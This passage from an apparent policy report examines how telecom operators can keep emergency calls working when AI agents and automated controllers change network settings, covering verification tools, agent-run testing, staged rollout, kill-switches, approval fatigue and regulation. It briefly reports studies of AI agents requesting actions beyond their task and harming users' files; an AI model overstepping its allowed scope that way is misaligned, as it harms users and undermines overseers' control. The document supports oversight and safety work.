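The tool needs a precise statement of what must hold. *CB-VER* offers a starting point: *CB-VER* (2026) checks that every node can reach a fixed destination, on artificial networks of up to 2,000 nodes. For emergency calls, the property could read:

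"An emergency call from any cell in service has a working path, even if any one cable or router fails. All of the call's packets reach the voice system, a gateway that is accepting emergency calls, and the call centre for that cell's area, and all the replies return. This holds for every route the network might choose."

In symbols, let P(c) be all the packets, in both directions, that an emergency call from cell c might need. Let A(c, f) be the ones that arrive when component f has failed. C is the set of all cells in service, and F contains every single failure as well as the case where nothing has failed. The new settings pass if

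A(c, f) = P(c) for every c in C and every f in F.

The word "every" matters because, as Brown and colleagues point out, "set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts" could mean all or some of A, and all or some of B. If the property required only some route to work, the faulty filter at R1 would pass. Including failures tests the backup routes before anyone needs them, but the check takes longer. With 2,000 possible failures and one minute for each, it would take 33 hours on one computer, or less than two hours on 20. A mast with only one cable can't pass the check when that cable fails, so the operator would have to list such exceptions and make sure no change adds to them.

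*A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, the 2015 paper that introduced Batfish, describes using this method on two university networks. The tool found many violations of three properties, and the operators confirmed that most were errors. But Batfish relies on a model of the routers' software, and the model may be wrong where manufacturers haven't documented what their software does, such as when a configuration refers to an undefined routing rule. Batfish can also report violations that don't matter, such as blocked packets with forged sender addresses.

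A call can have a route to a gateway and still fail because the gateway isn't accepting calls. Optus's sixteenth upgrade locked a gateway, and a check of routes alone could have missed this. The operator therefore has to add each gateway's status to the model.

### Rehearsing the change on a copy

A copy of the network can reveal faults that a model of its routes misses. Auge, Betts and colleagues (2026), in *Aether*, compare four ways to represent a network. A model such as Batfish covers a large network but includes no traffic, which a simulation adds. An emulation runs real router software on ordinary computers, so it can reveal undocumented behaviour, but it needs much more computing power. A physical replica is the most faithful but covers the smallest part of the network.

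Many operators have a board that reviews the test plan for each change and then the results. Aether, developed by Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom, uses AI agents to write the plan and run the tests on a copy of the network. People still decide whether to make each change. In tests on eight kinds of change, Aether blocked 94% of the faulty changes, and 64% of the changes it blocked were faulty.

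The test used equal numbers of good and faulty changes, so the second figure implies that Aether also blocked about half of the good ones. If 20 of an operator's next 1,000 changes were faulty, Aether would block about 19 of them along with roughly 500 good ones, and engineers would soon get used to overriding it. Most false alarms came from tests that weren't aimed at the main fault. Counting only the test that was aimed at it raises the 64% to 89%, but an operator facing an unknown fault can't tell which test that is. Aether used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a newer model might do better.

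The researchers also recreated two past incidents on a laboratory replica with 25 routers. Aether rejected the faulty change every time, in six to seven minutes. In one incident, half of the affected traffic disappeared at a single router, so a simple connection test would have passed half the time. In the other, the agents left the end-to-end connection test out of a quarter of their plans. The operator should therefore make the emergency-call property a fixed test, and let agents add other tests but never remove that one.

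A copy can also fall behind the live network. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) proposes that when this happens, or when the copy fails, the controller should carry on without it. For slower decisions, *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (2026) instead has the system reject any command the copy can't check in time and use a safe fallback. The check took 85 milliseconds in that study. Rejection is the better rule for a change that could remove someone's only signal, but a controller should still be able to wake a sleeping cell when the copy is down.

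### Staged rollout and its limits

Suppose that callers make 60 emergency calls an hour, spread evenly over a network. If a faulty change blocks every emergency call where it is installed, the number of blocked calls is

calls per hour × share of the network changed × hours until repair.

If an operator installs the change across the whole network and finds the fault after 13 hours, the fault blocks 60 × 1 × 13 = 780 calls. If the operator starts with 1% of the network and finds the fault in five minutes, it blocks 60 × 0.01 × 5/60 = 0.05 calls on average, or one call for every 20 such faults. Starting with 1% of the network reduces the number of blocked calls by a factor of 100, and finding the fault sooner reduces it by a further factor of 156.

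| Share of the network changed | Blocked calls if found in 5 minutes | Blocked calls if found after 13 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 7.8 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 78 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 390 |
| 100% | 5 | 780 |

The method assumes that a fault appears early. If a fault affects only an old type of gateway, which carries 10% of emergency calls and which the operator changes last, every earlier stage will pass. If staff have relaxed by then and take 13 hours to notice the fault, 78 calls will fail. Optus's first 15 upgrades had also gone well. Even if all the sites had been alike, 15 successes would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% per upgrade, at the 95% confidence level.

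To reduce this risk, the operator can include one example of every equipment type, software version and emergency call centre in the first stages, rather than starting with the easiest sites to reach. It can also keep the last stages small and apply the same checks to them as to the first. These steps slow the rollout. With a day's wait after each of ten stages, an urgent security fix would take more than a week, so the operator may have to shorten the waits for some changes.

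A small stage protects the rest of the network only if its effects stay local. In the outage with the incomplete map, the company had given the faulty update to only some of its regional programs, but their reports went into one map for the whole network, so the error reached everyone.

Old and new settings can conflict too. If router A's new settings send calls through B, while B's old settings send them through A, the calls circle between the two until someone updates B. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) says that deploying a new configuration without such temporary disruption is harder than finding the configuration. The operator should check the emergency-call property for each intermediate state as well as the final one.

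Closed loops need a running limit as well, because they make many small changes that nobody plans as a rollout. The operator might allow software to put at most 1% of a district's cells to sleep in any ten-minute period, and never two that cover the same place. All controllers have to share this allowance, since five programs with 1% each could together affect 5%. A separate program should enforce the limit, so that a faulty controller can't raise its own. The limit should apply only to putting cells to sleep, so that a controller can still wake every cell after a storm.

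### Rollback unless someone confirms

An engineer can't reverse a change that has cut off access to the router. The router can do it alone if it treats every change as temporary:

1. It saves the working settings and starts a timer, for example ten minutes.
2. It applies the new settings.
3. A separate program checks the result, including emergency calls.
4. If the checks pass, the program sends a confirmation. If none arrives, the router restores the saved settings.

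NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network equipment, includes this option as "confirmed commit". With a ten-minute timer, a fault in 1% of the example network would block 0.1 calls on average, even if nobody noticed the fault. The timer should count elapsed seconds and not rely on the date, which could be wrong.

Rollback doesn't help with a fault that first appears an hour after the change is confirmed. It may also restore the settings without restoring the service, for example when millions of phones have to reconnect. If another change has been made since, the old settings may no longer work with the rest of the network. The operator should therefore block other changes to the same equipment until the timer ends.

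### Emergency test calls in every area

Real emergency calls are too rare to reveal a local fault quickly. In the example, the national network carries 60 emergency calls an hour, so 1% of it carries an average of one every 100 minutes. If all the calls in that 1% failed, the national total would fall to 59.4 an hour, but the hourly total already varies by about eight in either direction by chance. Finding the fault within five minutes therefore requires test calls.

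If a fault blocks a share q of calls, the chance that at least one of n test calls fails is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

Three test calls have a 98% chance of detecting a fault that blocks 75% of calls. If the fault blocks only 10%, a 95% chance of detecting it requires 29 calls. These figures assume that each call could take a different path, so the operator should vary the phones and cells. Some of the phones should be restarted just before the test, since a phone that registered before the change may still work when one that registers afterward doesn't.

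The operator should test with emergency calls, because the network sets them up differently from ordinary calls. To avoid tying up call takers, it can arrange with the emergency service for an automatic system behind the same gateway to answer test calls, and test the last step to a human call taker less often. It should report the results separately for each gateway and call centre area, and a failure in any one area should stop the rollout, whatever the national average. The tests should continue through the next busy period, when faults that depend on load are most likely to appear.

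### What NGMN asks of AI agents

An AI agent's changes should go through all of these checks. NGMN also asks operators to control the agent itself. Besides human approval for high-risk steps and narrow, expiring access, known as least privilege, it wants:

- Identity: each agent can prove which agent it is, and keeps the same identity throughout its life, so that its record stays attached to it.
- Audit records: the agent leaves logs that let engineers trace what it did and why.
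- A kill-switch: it shuts the agent down in an orderly way that protects the live network and saves the logs.

NGMN presents these as requirements, not as results of trials. In Fierce Network's *NGMN*, the project's leaders said they did not know how far operators had introduced agent identities. They considered identity and least privilege essential once several agents work together on a live network, but not for an early trial with one agent.

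Bilal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after reviewing 185 sources. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change settings. They also warn that a check that has worked well in conventional software may not have been tested with an AI agent.

Least privilege has the clearest rationale. If an agent can reach only 1% of the example network, it can't directly block calls in the other 99%. But taking away an agent's access doesn't undo its changes and may stop it from repairing them, so access that expires needs to be paired with automatic rollback. Identity and audit records mainly help staff find out what happened and remove the right agent.

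Sharma (2026), in *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks*, proposes matching the check to the danger. Sharma, who works at Ericsson, gives the example of a program that wants to switch off an idle cell that provides the only emergency coverage in its area. The system scores the decision:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Affects one cell | 1 |
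| Switches something off | 3 |
| Serves emergency calls | 6 |
| Program acts alone | 2 |
| Takes some time to reverse | 1 |
| No unusual pattern of changes | 0 |
| Total | 13 |

Thirteen points is just enough for the strictest check, in which three independent validators must all agree. Two object, so the cell stays on.

The margin is too small for a decision like this. If the program worked under supervision, the total would be 12 and only one validator would check the decision. In Sharma's example, one of the three validators approves the shutdown because the cell has no traffic. The score also depends on the network having a "slice", a separate virtual network, for emergency services. Without slices, the system treats the cell as ordinary broadband and gives it 10 points. An operator should apply the strict coverage condition whatever the score. Sharma also suggests a version of this condition.

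When decisions must be very fast, Sharma's design checks them only against preset limits and looks for suspicious patterns afterwards, which he acknowledges is less safe. He has not tested the design on a network.

### Approval fatigue and delay

Human approval is the safeguard with the most direct evidence, and the results are discouraging. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people using ordinary human approval allowed 40% of the requests they saw from an AI agent to act beyond its task. People who had written their own rules for the agent allowed 67%. The rules affected which requests people saw, so the difference doesn't prove that writing rules made them careless.

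Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear. The reports include only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works. None of the three studies concerned phone networks, where engineers may be more careful, but engineers on a night shift with a long queue of requests would face the same pressures.

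Too many requests also cause delay. If they arrive at random and one reviewer takes an average of three minutes over each, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

3 × b ÷ (1 − b) minutes,

where b is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With six requests an hour, b is 0.3 and the wait is just over a minute. With 18 an hour, b is 0.9 and the wait is 27 minutes. A reviewer who hurries to shorten the queue will miss more errors.

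Software can keep approval requests rare by rejecting any change that fails the emergency-call property and carrying out low-risk, easily reversed changes without asking. Requests for other changes should state both the command and its effect, such as "three villages would depend on one cell". If a request is refused, the software should also block other routes to the same outcome.

An operator can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting faulty requests that the system will never carry out. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, their true catch rate is probably between 45% and 74%. The test should include night shifts and busy periods, and the operator should not count on reviewers to catch a larger share of errors than they did in the test.

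## Meeting the legal duties on outages and emergency calls

Telecoms law generally holds an operator responsible for its network, so a blocked emergency call is usually the same breach whether an engineer, a script or an AI agent blocked it. The main duties are to keep emergency calls working, build a resilient network, report outages, help callers afterwards and control automated systems. Regulators were revising several of these rules in 2025 and 2026, so an operator should check the current text before relying on a threshold or deadline.

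### Keeping emergency calls working

Australia's rules are unusually strict because they apply to each call. Under ACMA's *Telecommunications (Emergency Call Service) Determination 2019* (2025), a phone company must give anyone who dials Triple Zero access to the service (section 15). It must also make sure the call reaches the point where Telstra, which answers these calls, takes over (section 19). Both duties apply regardless of how many customers an outage affects or whether anyone was careless.

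The main exception is for matters beyond the company's control. The determination's examples include a power cut at the customer's home, damage by a third party, and a cyberattack that the company took reasonable measures against. The list isn't complete, so an operator could argue that a fault in a supplier's AI model was also beyond its control, but this would be difficult if the operator chose the model and let it change the network.

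The wilting rule covers only base stations that have lost all connection to the core. A broader duty, in section 74, took effect on the same day. During larger outages that affect emergency calls, whether or not the core has failed, the operator must take all reasonable steps to ensure that its network does not impede camp-on. This duty would be more useful than wilting in an outage like Optus's in September 2025.

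In July 2026 ACMA took Optus Mobile to the Federal Court over that outage, alleging that the company breached sections 15 and 19 on 1,005 occasions. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per contravention, or about A$251 million in total. ACMA has not publicly explained how it counted the breaches. Because 1,005 is odd, the total can't be exactly two breaches for each failed call. A roughly even split between the two sections would mean about 500 calls under each, slightly more than the 455 that Optus's own investigation found had never connected.

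The maximum penalty for the 2025 outage is A$251 million, or about A$550,000 per failed call, but the actual penalty could be lower. Optus companies paid just over A$12 million in penalties for the 2023 outage, or about A$4,400 per failed call. ACMA said it went to court partly because the second major failure came so soon after the first. Parliament has since increased some civil penalties, with effect from 31 October 2025, after the outage. The A$250,000 cap may therefore no longer apply to new breaches.

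The United Kingdom judges an operator's preparations more than each call. The regulator Ofcom's General Condition A3 requires providers to take "all necessary measures" to ensure uninterrupted access to the emergency services. BT, which answers 999 calls, breached it on 25 June 2023:

1. A configuration error on a server disrupted the call handlers' systems, and calls began to drop.
2. BT tried to switch to its backup platform but failed at first, because the instructions were poorly documented and staff were unfamiliar with the process.
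3. The switch eventually worked, but the backup platform struggled with the number of calls.

Nearly 14,000 emergency call attempts failed over ten and a half hours. Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million in July 2024, after a 30% reduction because BT settled. Ofcom had no confirmed reports of serious harm. It mainly criticised BT for being badly prepared for a failure, with inadequate warning systems and procedures.

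A British operator that had thoroughly tested its automated controller and practised switching it off could use that record to argue that it had taken all necessary measures. In Australia, the same record might reduce the penalty but would not by itself excuse a failed call.

The EU's rule resembles the British one. Article 108 of the European Electronic Communications Code requires providers of voice services to take all necessary measures to ensure uninterrupted access to emergency services, and Article 109 makes calls to 112 free. The code is a directive, so each country writes its own law to implement it. The Digital Networks Act, which the European Commission proposed in January 2026, would replace the code with a regulation that applies directly in every member state.

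In the United States, mobile operators must pass on all 911 calls, even from phones without a contract. The FCC has usually settled its investigations. In 2021, T-Mobile agreed to pay $19.5 million for an outage in which more than 23,000 calls to 911 failed, or about $830 per failed call.

Australian operators are also responsible for some failures that start in the phone. They must identify models that can't reach Triple Zero on their own network and on others, warn the owners, and stop serving those phones after 28 to 35 days. Optus' *Submission to Triple Zero Custodian* (2026) objects that phone makers can break emergency calling with a software update but have no continuing legal duty to fix it. The objection has merit, since operators can't test every phone brought into the country. But network changes can also make a phone fail, so an operator should test common models after its software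 changes settings that affect emergency calls.

### Emergency roaming

Camp-on works without help from the failed operator. In emergency roaming, operators agree to accept one another's customers on their networks, which can restore ordinary calls and data as well as emergency calls.

Canada's main operators signed such an agreement in September 2022, at the government's insistence, after the Rogers outage. It also covers mutual assistance and communication with the public. Rogers' competitors had offered help during the outage, but Rogers couldn't move its customers to their networks because it had lost access to the systems needed to do so.

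Japan's arrangement deals with this problem directly. A failure at the operator KDDI in July 2022 disrupted service for more than 60 hours, and in April 2026 Japan's mobile operators introduced a shared service called JAPAN Roaming. It has two modes:

- Full roaming gives guests calls, texts and slow data. The failed operator's core still has to confirm who they are, so this mode suits damaged masts better than a failed core.
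- Emergency-only roaming works without the failed core, but the police or ambulance service can't ring the caller back.

A dependency map that listed only "roaming" as the backup would not show this difference. FCC rules adopted in 2022 also require US operators to make roaming arrangements for disasters. These rules were designed with hurricanes and wildfires in mind, so an operator should check whether its arrangements would also work after a software failure in its core network.

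### Building a resilient network

Section 11 of ACMA's determination requires Australian operators either to give the networks that carry emergency calls "diversity and redundancy" or to have written arrangements for another company to carry the calls. Diversity means at least two independent connections that take different physical routes and share no point except the ends.

That definition works well for cut cables but not for failures in shared software. Two cables on opposite sides of a city would meet it even if one controller could disconnect both, so an operator can comply and still have a common-cause failure.

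The US rule has a similar gap, because its annual certification has no separate item for an automated controller that can reach every circuit. Companies that deliver 911 calls to local call centres must certify that they have taken reasonable measures on three subjects: separate circuits, backup power at their main sites, and separate paths for monitoring the network. The FCC adopted these rules in 2013, after a 2012 storm cut off 911 for millions of people.

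Next-generation 911 adds a difficulty because its internet-based calls may pass through companies that the FCC did not have in mind when it wrote the 2013 rules. In 2024 the FCC required phone companies to deliver calls in the new format once a local 911 authority asks for it and is ready. In March 2025 it proposed extending the reliability duties to more of the companies that run the new systems. Bell's September 2026 outage in Canada is a good reason to do so, because a latent fault in one such platform affected several provinces.

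Broader duties in the UK and the EU can apply to software. In its resilience guidance of September 2024, which covers the control plane, Ofcom advises operators to avoid single points of failure, make important sites fail over automatically, and have suitable processes and training. An operator may take another approach if it can justify it. The EU's NIS2 directive requires measures against all hazards, including accidental failures as well as cyberattacks. These measures include backups, crisis management and checks on suppliers. The maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

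Canada's CRTC has long required the companies that run 911 networks to take all reasonable measures to make them reliable. In 2025 it began consulting on resilience rules for telecoms networks more generally.

None of these rules sets a minimum share of emergency calls that must get through. In Australia, Telstra's call takers must answer 85% of the calls that reach them within 5 seconds and 95% within 10 seconds, measured every day. But the Triple Zero Custodian's *Triple Zero Legislative and Regulatory Review* (2026) says there are "no specific performance standards" for the networks that carry calls to them. The Custodian, a role held by the head of the federal communications department, is considering whether to recommend such standards and will report in March 2027.

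In its *Triple Zero Legislative and Regulatory Review* (2026), the consumer group ACCAN calls for minimum standards for mobile service and public reporting of performance. Optus would rather have a target for the share of calls completed than detailed technical rules, because operators build their networks differently. These positions differ less than they seem to, and how the target is designed matters more than which position is adopted.

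An operator that carries 400 emergency calls an hour handles about 3.5 million a year. If 455 fail in one outage, it still completes 99.987% of the year's calls and would meet a national target of 99.9%. A useful standard would apply to each gateway and each hour. In hours with very few calls, a single failure could breach any percentage target, so the standard would also have to allow for those hours, perhaps by adding test calls.

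### Reporting outages

| Place | What triggers a report | First report or updates | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 100,000 services, or all of an operator's services in a state or territory, for over 60 minutes. Lower thresholds outside cities: 1,000 regional services for over 6 hours, or 250 remote ones for over 3 hours | At least every 6 hours for the first 24 hours, then daily | 45 days after service returns, for the largest outages only |
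| United States | At least 30 minutes and 900,000 user-minutes, or certain 911 failures | 2 hours to the FCC, 30 minutes to affected 911 centres | 30 days, after an initial report within 3 days |
| Canada (interim rule of 2023) | Over 100,000 subscribers for more than an hour, or any outage of a 911 network, among other triggers | 2 hours | 14 days |
| EU (NIS2) | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details | One month after the detailed notice |
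| United Kingdom (Ofcom guidance) | For example, 1,000 people unable to call 999 for an hour | 3 hours if urgent, otherwise 72 hours | When Ofcom asks for more |
| Japan | For emergency calls, 30,000 users for an hour | Promptly | 30 days |

The Australian row covers outages that affect emergency calls. In 2025, the CRTC took steps to replace Canada's interim rule and the FCC proposed simplifying its reports, so the Canadian and US rows need checking first.

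The same outage can require a report in one country but not in another. If 20,000 people in a city lost all service for 50 minutes, the total would be a million user-minutes, which is enough to require a report in the United States but falls below the Australian, British and Japanese thresholds in the table. Australia's lower thresholds apply only in regional and remote areas, so an outage that cut off 90,000 services in Sydney for two days would not trigger the duty to share information with emergency services. Even if someone died during a ten-minute failure of the only cell in a valley, the outage would probably not reach a fixed threshold in any country.

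Another problem is that the Australian definition of an outage may not cover one that blocks only emergency calls. It requires that a customer can't "establish and maintain" a service, and during the September 2025 outage ordinary calls soon recovered. ACMA's *Proposed amendments to the Telecommunications (Emergency Call Service) Determination 2019* (2026) would add a note that a phone service counts as lost if the customer can't make a call, including an emergency call. The clarification would be valuable because the duties to check on callers and to write a full report depend on the same definition. Consultation closed on 14 September, and ACMA's *Proposed updates to the Emergency Call Service Determination* (2026) lists the changes as under review.

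The US, Canadian and EU deadlines start when the operator learns of the outage. An operator that monitors emergency calls poorly therefore gets more time than one that monitors them well. Optus did not realise that emergency calls were failing until about 13 hours after its 2025 outage began, so even a two-hour deadline would not have led to a warning that morning.

Operators' outage reports also depend on what their equipment recorded. Verizon's mobile network failed for about ten hours on 14 January 2026, which the company blamed on a software issue. The FCC opened an inquiry and invited the public to describe the effects. Public accounts can reveal calls that the network never detected. The FCC normally keeps operators' outage reports confidential, so such inquiries are often outsiders' main source of detail.

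### Do reports get in the way of repairs?

Operators argue that they have to write notices when their staff should be fixing the network. Optus complains that the requirements are prescriptive and says operators send outage information by email or other ad hoc channels. It wants the Custodian to run one platform that automatically collects this information from every operator, so that their staff can concentrate on the outage. It also thinks full reports are of little use after natural disasters, and fears that ACMA and the Custodian will make conflicting requests.

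The Australian authorities gave their reasons for the rule in documents published before Optus's submission. The Triple Zero Custodian explains that emergency services need clear information during an outage to decide what to do and what to tell the public. The rule also makes allowances for a crisis. ACMA's determination requires only information the operator already has, and lets the operator agree a later date for the full report.

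In a 14-hour outage across four states and territories, an operator would send at least two or three rounds of updates, and more if the situation kept changing. Each round would go to about 17 organisations: police, fire and ambulance in each place, the two companies that answer emergency calls, and three federal bodies. That makes roughly 50 messages, though one email could go to everyone, and someone not working on repairs could send it. Under separate rules, operators must also update customers every six hours on the first day and daily after that, according to ACMA's *Rules for significant and major outages*.

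This is a modest burden for an operator with thousands of staff, so it is a weak argument for fewer updates. Optus's platform is still a good idea, because automatic updates would reach ambulance services sooner. In November 2025, the European Commission similarly proposed a single place to file the incident reports that several EU laws require. Such a system would need a connection that does not rely on the failed network. A person should still phone the emergency services, because software that has wrongly assessed an outage would also misreport it.

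Optus's broader objection is that each new duty adds cost, and that regulators should review the changes of 2024 and 2025 before adding more. A review is reasonable, but waiting is also risky. Optus had a major emergency-call failure in 2023 and a second one six weeks before the new rules took effect.

### Helping callers afterwards

In Australia, ACMA's determination requires a phone company to check on anyone whose emergency call failed in a major outage, and to do so as soon as practicable after it learns of the outage. The company can ring the caller and refer the case to the police if nobody answers. For a mobile caller, it can instead send a text, then a second text if there is no reply, and refer the case to the police if that also goes unanswered. The determination allows a "reasonable time" for each reply but does not define the term.

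The company does not have to check on a caller it can't identify, one who later got through, or a mobile caller whose phone has moved since the call. The last exception is risky, because a phone also moves when a relative gives up on getting an ambulance and drives the patient to hospital. An operator that automates its welfare checks should not let software close a case only because the phone has moved.

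These checks come too late to help someone in cardiac arrest, but they can help in a slower emergency, such as when a person has fallen and can't get up. They also give investigators a list of callers to trace. The Triple Zero Custodian found that operators carry out the checks inconsistently, and that those who do more than the law requires create extra work for the police. Shared rules on which callers to refer and what information to include would reduce that work without leaving callers unchecked.

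Such a detailed duty appears unusual. The US rules concentrate on warning 911 centres, which can then publish another number or watch for missed calls. Under FCC rules adopted in 2022, the phone company must give them whatever information it has within 30 minutes of discovering the outage and follow up within two hours. An operator in any country could both warn emergency centres and carry out welfare checks, since an early warning can prevent failed calls and a welfare check finds the people whose calls failed anyway.

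### When the EU AI Act applies

Of these six jurisdictions, only the EU appears to have a general AI law with binding safety requirements for AI in telecoms networks. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025, and Japan's law of the same year mainly promotes the technology. The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) treats a network controller as high-risk if it passes four tests:

1. It is an AI system. Software that only follows rules written by people does not count, so many of today's closed loops fall outside the Act.
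2. It helps to manage or operate critical digital infrastructure. This includes public telecoms networks.
3. The supplier intends it to be used as a safety component.
4. No exemption applies. The Act exempts some systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting fault reports for an engineer, if they pose no significant risk.

The third test is the hardest to apply. The Act defines safety components to include any part whose failure endangers people's health or safety. But its introduction describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people and are "not necessary in order for the system to function". It gives fire alarm controls in a data centre as an example.

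AI that decides when to wilt a tower would probably qualify on either reading, because its purpose is to get emergency calls through. An energy-saving program that can switch off a valley's only cell might qualify under the definition but not under the narrower description, since nobody installed it to protect anyone. A controller that routes all of a network's traffic could fall outside the narrower description because the network can't run without it. That would be strange, since its failure could do the most harm. The introduction is not binding, but courts use it to interpret the law. The Act tells the Commission to publish guidelines with examples, and an operator should compare its controllers with them.

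If a controller is high-risk, its supplier must:

- identify foreseeable risks to health and safety, reduce them, and judge what remains acceptable
- test the system before it goes on the market or into service
- use suitable data, keep technical documentation and make the system record logs
- design it so that people can oversee it and stop it
- sign a declaration that it complies.

The operator must follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. An operator that builds a controller for its own use also has the supplier's duties. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

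The supplier must also report serious incidents, within ten days if someone has died and within two days if the incident causes a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. An outage that engineers repair after 14 hours may not count as irreversible, so the two-day limit might not apply.

These requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for such systems. A controller in use by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. An operator could therefore install one in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting the requirements, although the ordinary telecoms duties would still apply.

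### Does any rule require proof of safety before use?

No rule in the six jurisdictions appears to require an operator to prove that an automated controller is safe before switching it on, though several partly require this.

The AI Act comes closest to requiring proof beforehand, because it requires tests and a declaration before the system is used. But for critical infrastructure, the supplier assesses its own system without an outside body. The Act requires the risk to be acceptable, which is more realistic than requiring proof, but a supplier could judge the risk acceptable without testing whether emergency calls still work in each area.

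In Australia, section 80 of ACMA's determination requires an operator to submit a plan for limiting harm to callers at least six months before certain major changes to its network. ACMA does not have to approve the plan, and the operator can submit it later if it gives reasons. The duty covers only changes that will "fundamentally and adversely" alter how the network carries emergency calls, such as introducing a new generation of mobile technology, closing an old one or adopting a new protocol for emergency calls. An operator that believes its AI controller is harmless would conclude that it needs no plan, so the duty misses cases where the operator is wrong.

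Section 75 requires reasonable steps to test that emergency calls get through, including calls made by camp-on. It does not link the tests to changes in the network or set how often they must happen. ACMA registered a separate industry code on network and phone testing in late 2025.

The Parliament of Australia's *Telecommunications Legislation Amendment (Triple Zero Custodian and Emergency Calling Powers) Act 2025* lets the regulator, ACMA, direct an operator to provide information about how it tests software that affects emergency calls. If the Custodian requests such a direction, ACMA must normally issue it within seven days. ACMA issued the first direction in November 2025, requiring Optus to explain its outage procedures and its testing before system changes, according to ACMA's *Action on telco consumer protections*. ACMA can also direct an operator to take steps towards developing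 new procedures, which might include one for testing controllers. So far the public record shows requests for information, which can expose poor testing but don't stop a controller from going live.

The American and Canadian rules on 911 reliability have no separate requirements for automated controllers. Under Ofcom's guidance and NIS2, operators are expected to manage the risks of their systems. A regulator could reasonably ask for test results under either, but neither requires a system to pass a test before an operator can use it.

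The industry is likely to resist a special rule. The Australian Telecommunications Alliance opposes regulating "speculative or unknown technologies" until they are better understood, and prefers laws that don't depend on the technology. Such laws have worked fairly well for duties like carrying emergency calls, which cover AI without mentioning it. But the penalty comes after the harm, and an operator may run a dangerous controller for years before the rare failure happens.

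A rule could avoid both problems by applying to any software that can change emergency calling across a large area, whether or not it uses AI. Before such software acted alone, the operator would have to show the regulator that it had checked emergency calls in every area, that a separate program limited how much of the network the software could change at once, and that staff had practised switching the software off. This evidence would be easier to check than a general claim that the risk is acceptable, though it would not prove the software safe. Operators can keep the same evidence on file until a regulator requires it, and it would also help them answer an ACMA direction, support a defence before Ofcom and prepare the documentation for the AI Act.
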